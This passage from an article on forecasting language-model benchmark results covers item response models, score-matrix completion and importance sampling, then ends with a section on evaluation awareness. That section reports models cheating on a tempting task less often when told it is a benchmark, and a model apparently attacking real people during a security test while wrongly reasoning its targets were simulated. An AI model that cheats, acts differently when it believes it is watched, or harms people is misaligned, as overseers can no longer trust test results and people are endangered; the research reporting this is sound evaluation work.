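All the models date from 2022 to 2024, and Gevers and Daelemans scored every task by log-likelihood. They chose this method because it treats very different tasks the same way, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording, so a paraphrase might do better if the models wrote out their answers. The results are good evidence that revising a benchmark does not automatically make it a better predictor, but weak evidence about tests that average over wordings or balance common and rare tasks.

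### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 items

The baseline for any new test design is how well ordinary scores already predict results. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected results from 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They asked how few items a model needs to answer before its accuracy on other tasks becomes predictable.

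Their method extends the statistical model that PromptEval uses for wordings. The probability that model *m* answers item *x* correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_x(g_m+\mathbf{s}_m\cdot\mathbf{k}_x-\delta_x)}}$$

Here *g*ₘ is the model's general ability, which matters for every item. The list **s**ₘ contains a few narrower abilities, and **k**ₓ measures how much the item depends on each. The item's difficulty is δₓ, and αₓ describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.

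Krumdick and colleagues estimated the items' properties from the answers of 55 models. They then tested the other ten models one item at a time, each time choosing the item that would most improve the predictions. This is usually an item that the model has a 50% chance of getting right. In the simplest version of the method, the information from an item is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of getting it right. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so an item at 50% gives about five times as much information as one at 95%.

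After 16 items, predicted accuracy was off by an average of less than 7 percentage points across 112 tasks that the tested model had not attempted. After 128 items, the average error was below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers measured true accuracy on only 128 items per task. At 50% accuracy, chance variation in a sample of that size could account for an average error of up to 3.5 points.

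Predictions also tended to improve when a fixed number of randomly chosen items was spread across more tasks. Test designers can use this result even without frequency counts.

The 112 tasks were new only to the model being tested. The other 55 models had already answered the tasks' items, and Krumdick and colleagues used those answers to determine each item's difficulty. They also split the models at random, so the 55 could include models from the same family as the tested one. Leaving out whole families would be a harder test. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

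### Filling in a table of benchmark scores

BenchPress needs no answers to individual items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in this table had a score, and BenchPress predicts the rest. With percentage scores converted to log-odds, its prediction for model *m* on benchmark *b* is

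$$\hat{x}_{mb}=\bar{x}+(\bar{x}_m-\bar{x})+(\bar{x}_b-\bar{x})+\mathbf{u}_m\cdot\mathbf{v}_b$$

The first three terms are the overall average, how far the model is above or below it, and how far the benchmark is above or below it. The last term corrects for models that do unusually well or badly on certain kinds of benchmark, using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They reported the median because a few errors were very large. On a typical benchmark, the predicted scores put 83.8% of model pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

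A stricter test used only models released before the one being predicted. Across 27 newer models, the typical median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress had one score for the new model and 4.8 when it had five. These figures somewhat understate the error because the known scores count as predictions with zero error.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 with them. GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of the published scores, so the second figure is a less reliable guide to how well it would predict scores on a new benchmark.

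Some of the remaining error probably comes from differences in how developers run their tests. About four in five scores came from the developers' own publications, which used different prompts, settings and amounts of reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points, which is larger than BenchPress's typical error. Controlling wording and format more carefully could therefore improve predictions, even if two numbers are enough to describe each model's abilities.

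### Predicting a benchmark nobody has run

Both methods need other models' results on the task to be predicted. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, need only the new benchmark's prompts. They take a coding benchmark that the model has already completed and give more weight to items that resemble the new prompts. The weight of an old prompt *t* is

$$w(t)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(t)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

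If a type of prompt makes up 10% of the old benchmark and 30% of the new one, each old item of that type counts three times. This works like reweighting frequency bins to match a user's work, except that a neural network estimates how common each kind of prompt is. In tests on nine benchmarks, the average error for code correctness was 1.1 percentage points. But all four models belonged to the CodeLlama family, and every task involved writing code.

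The method also depends on the old benchmark containing every kind of prompt that appears in the new one. If the old benchmark has no items in an obscure programming language, reweighting its items cannot show how the model handles that language. Including rare tasks in a test makes it possible to forecast results on later benchmarks that contain those tasks.

### General ability as the baseline

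Ordinary scores predict so much because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the BenchPress table, the main pattern was a general factor that raised or lowered scores on all 133 benchmarks together. In the largest sets of models and benchmarks that had no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation.

The second factor had coding and long-document benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and web search benchmarks at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work linking this factor to how much a model was trained on a benchmark's kind of task. If that is right, ordinary scores already contain some of the information that a frequency-controlled test is meant to provide.

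A strong general factor makes it hard for a new test to add anything. Suppose general ability correlates 0.80 with accuracy on a firm's work. An average of ordinary benchmarks correlates 0.95 with general ability, and a new test correlates 0.90 with it. If the two have nothing else in common with each other or with the firm's work, their correlations with that work are

$$0.80\times0.95=0.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.80\times0.90=0.72$$

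The new test adds little to the ordinary average as a predictor of the firm's results, although it looks like a good predictor on its own. The average alone explains 57.8% of the variation in those results, and adding the new test raises this only to 59.6%. This gain comes only from measuring general ability more precisely.

Kearns examined what such a general factor represents, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve, and the largest factor's share fell to 41%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave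 almost the same shares, so most of the change seems to come from the shape of the curve.

Kearns's model also gives each task an error term. If a task's instructions confuse some language models, the lost points can be counted as error on that task instead of lowering the estimates of those models' abilities. The usual alternative, principal component analysis, has no such term. But an error term for each task cannot remove an effect that all the tasks share. Every task in this dataset was multiple choice with log-likelihood scoring, so practice with that format could still look like general ability.

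To compare the two approaches, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to estimate how these abilities related to the left-out task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error (on a transformed scale) was 1.156 with the error terms, 1.473 without them, and 3.561 using model size alone. The difference between the first two figures was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The experiment therefore does not establish that allowing for task-specific errors improves prediction, although doing so is sensible.

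The much larger error for size alone is a reason to compare any new test with a forecast based on several ordinary scores.

### A direct test of the designs

A direct study would give each design the same budget, for example 1,000 responses per model, and compare how well the results predict accuracy on other tasks. Four tests would separate the benefit of controlling frequency from the benefit of controlling wording:

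| Test | Items | Wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A random sample from existing benchmarks | One per task |
| Frequency control | Half from common tasks, half from rare ones | One per task |
| Wording control | The same items as the ordinary test | Ten per task, divided among the items |
| Both controls | Half from common tasks, half from rare ones | Ten per task, divided among the items |

People who have not seen the tests should choose the criterion tasks, ideally from records of what users ask. They might pick ten common and ten rare tasks and keep the users' own wordings. With 400 items per task, the standard error for each task would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Every test and criterion task should have a scoring method that people have checked by hand.

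The analysis would leave out one model family at a time. A baseline regression would predict accuracy on each criterion task from the models' release dates and a general ability score based on public benchmarks. The researchers would then add each test's scores in turn and record how much the prediction error fell. The frequency-controlled test would supply two scores, one for common tasks and one for rare ones. The ordinary test should also supply two, such as one for easy items and one for hard items, so that the frequency-controlled test does not reduce the error more merely because it adds more predictors.

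This regression needs results from other model families on the same criterion task. To predict accuracy on a task that no model has attempted, the researchers would also have to leave out that task. They could estimate from the remaining tasks how accuracy depends on a model's two scores and a task's frequency, then apply that relationship to the omitted task.

Controlling frequency should help most on rare criterion tasks. It may make predictions for common tasks slightly worse, because fewer of the test's items are common. The study should therefore report errors separately for rare and common tasks. If the controlled tests did not reduce prediction error even on rare tasks, designers would have little reason to count task frequencies.

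The number of model families limits how small a benefit the study could detect. Suppose a design reduces the average error by 1 percentage point, and this benefit varies between families with a standard deviation of 2 points. The number of families needed is roughly

$$n\approx7.85\times\left(\frac{2}{1}\right)^2\approx31$$

at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. With six families, as in the commonsense study, the benefit would have to be at least 2.3 points. Krumdick and colleagues tested models from 26 organisations, so a study large enough to detect a modest benefit is difficult but feasible.

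None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison. Researchers could start with the answers that Krumdick and colleagues have published, without collecting new ones from the models. They could rate the items for atypicality, choose one set at random and another with equal numbers of typical and unusual items, and see which set better predicts results on the remaining tasks. Atypicality is only a rough substitute for frequency, however, and a study of wording would still need new data.

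### Prompts that look like tests

Predicting behaviour such as cheating is also difficult because a model may act differently when a prompt looks like a test. According to Anthropic figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. One example comes from an experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The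 cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single, hand-picked task, and peralice calls the result tentative. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. When they simulated the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A low rate of cheating or harm on an obvious test may therefore poorly predict behaviour in use, and testers should at least compare prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't.
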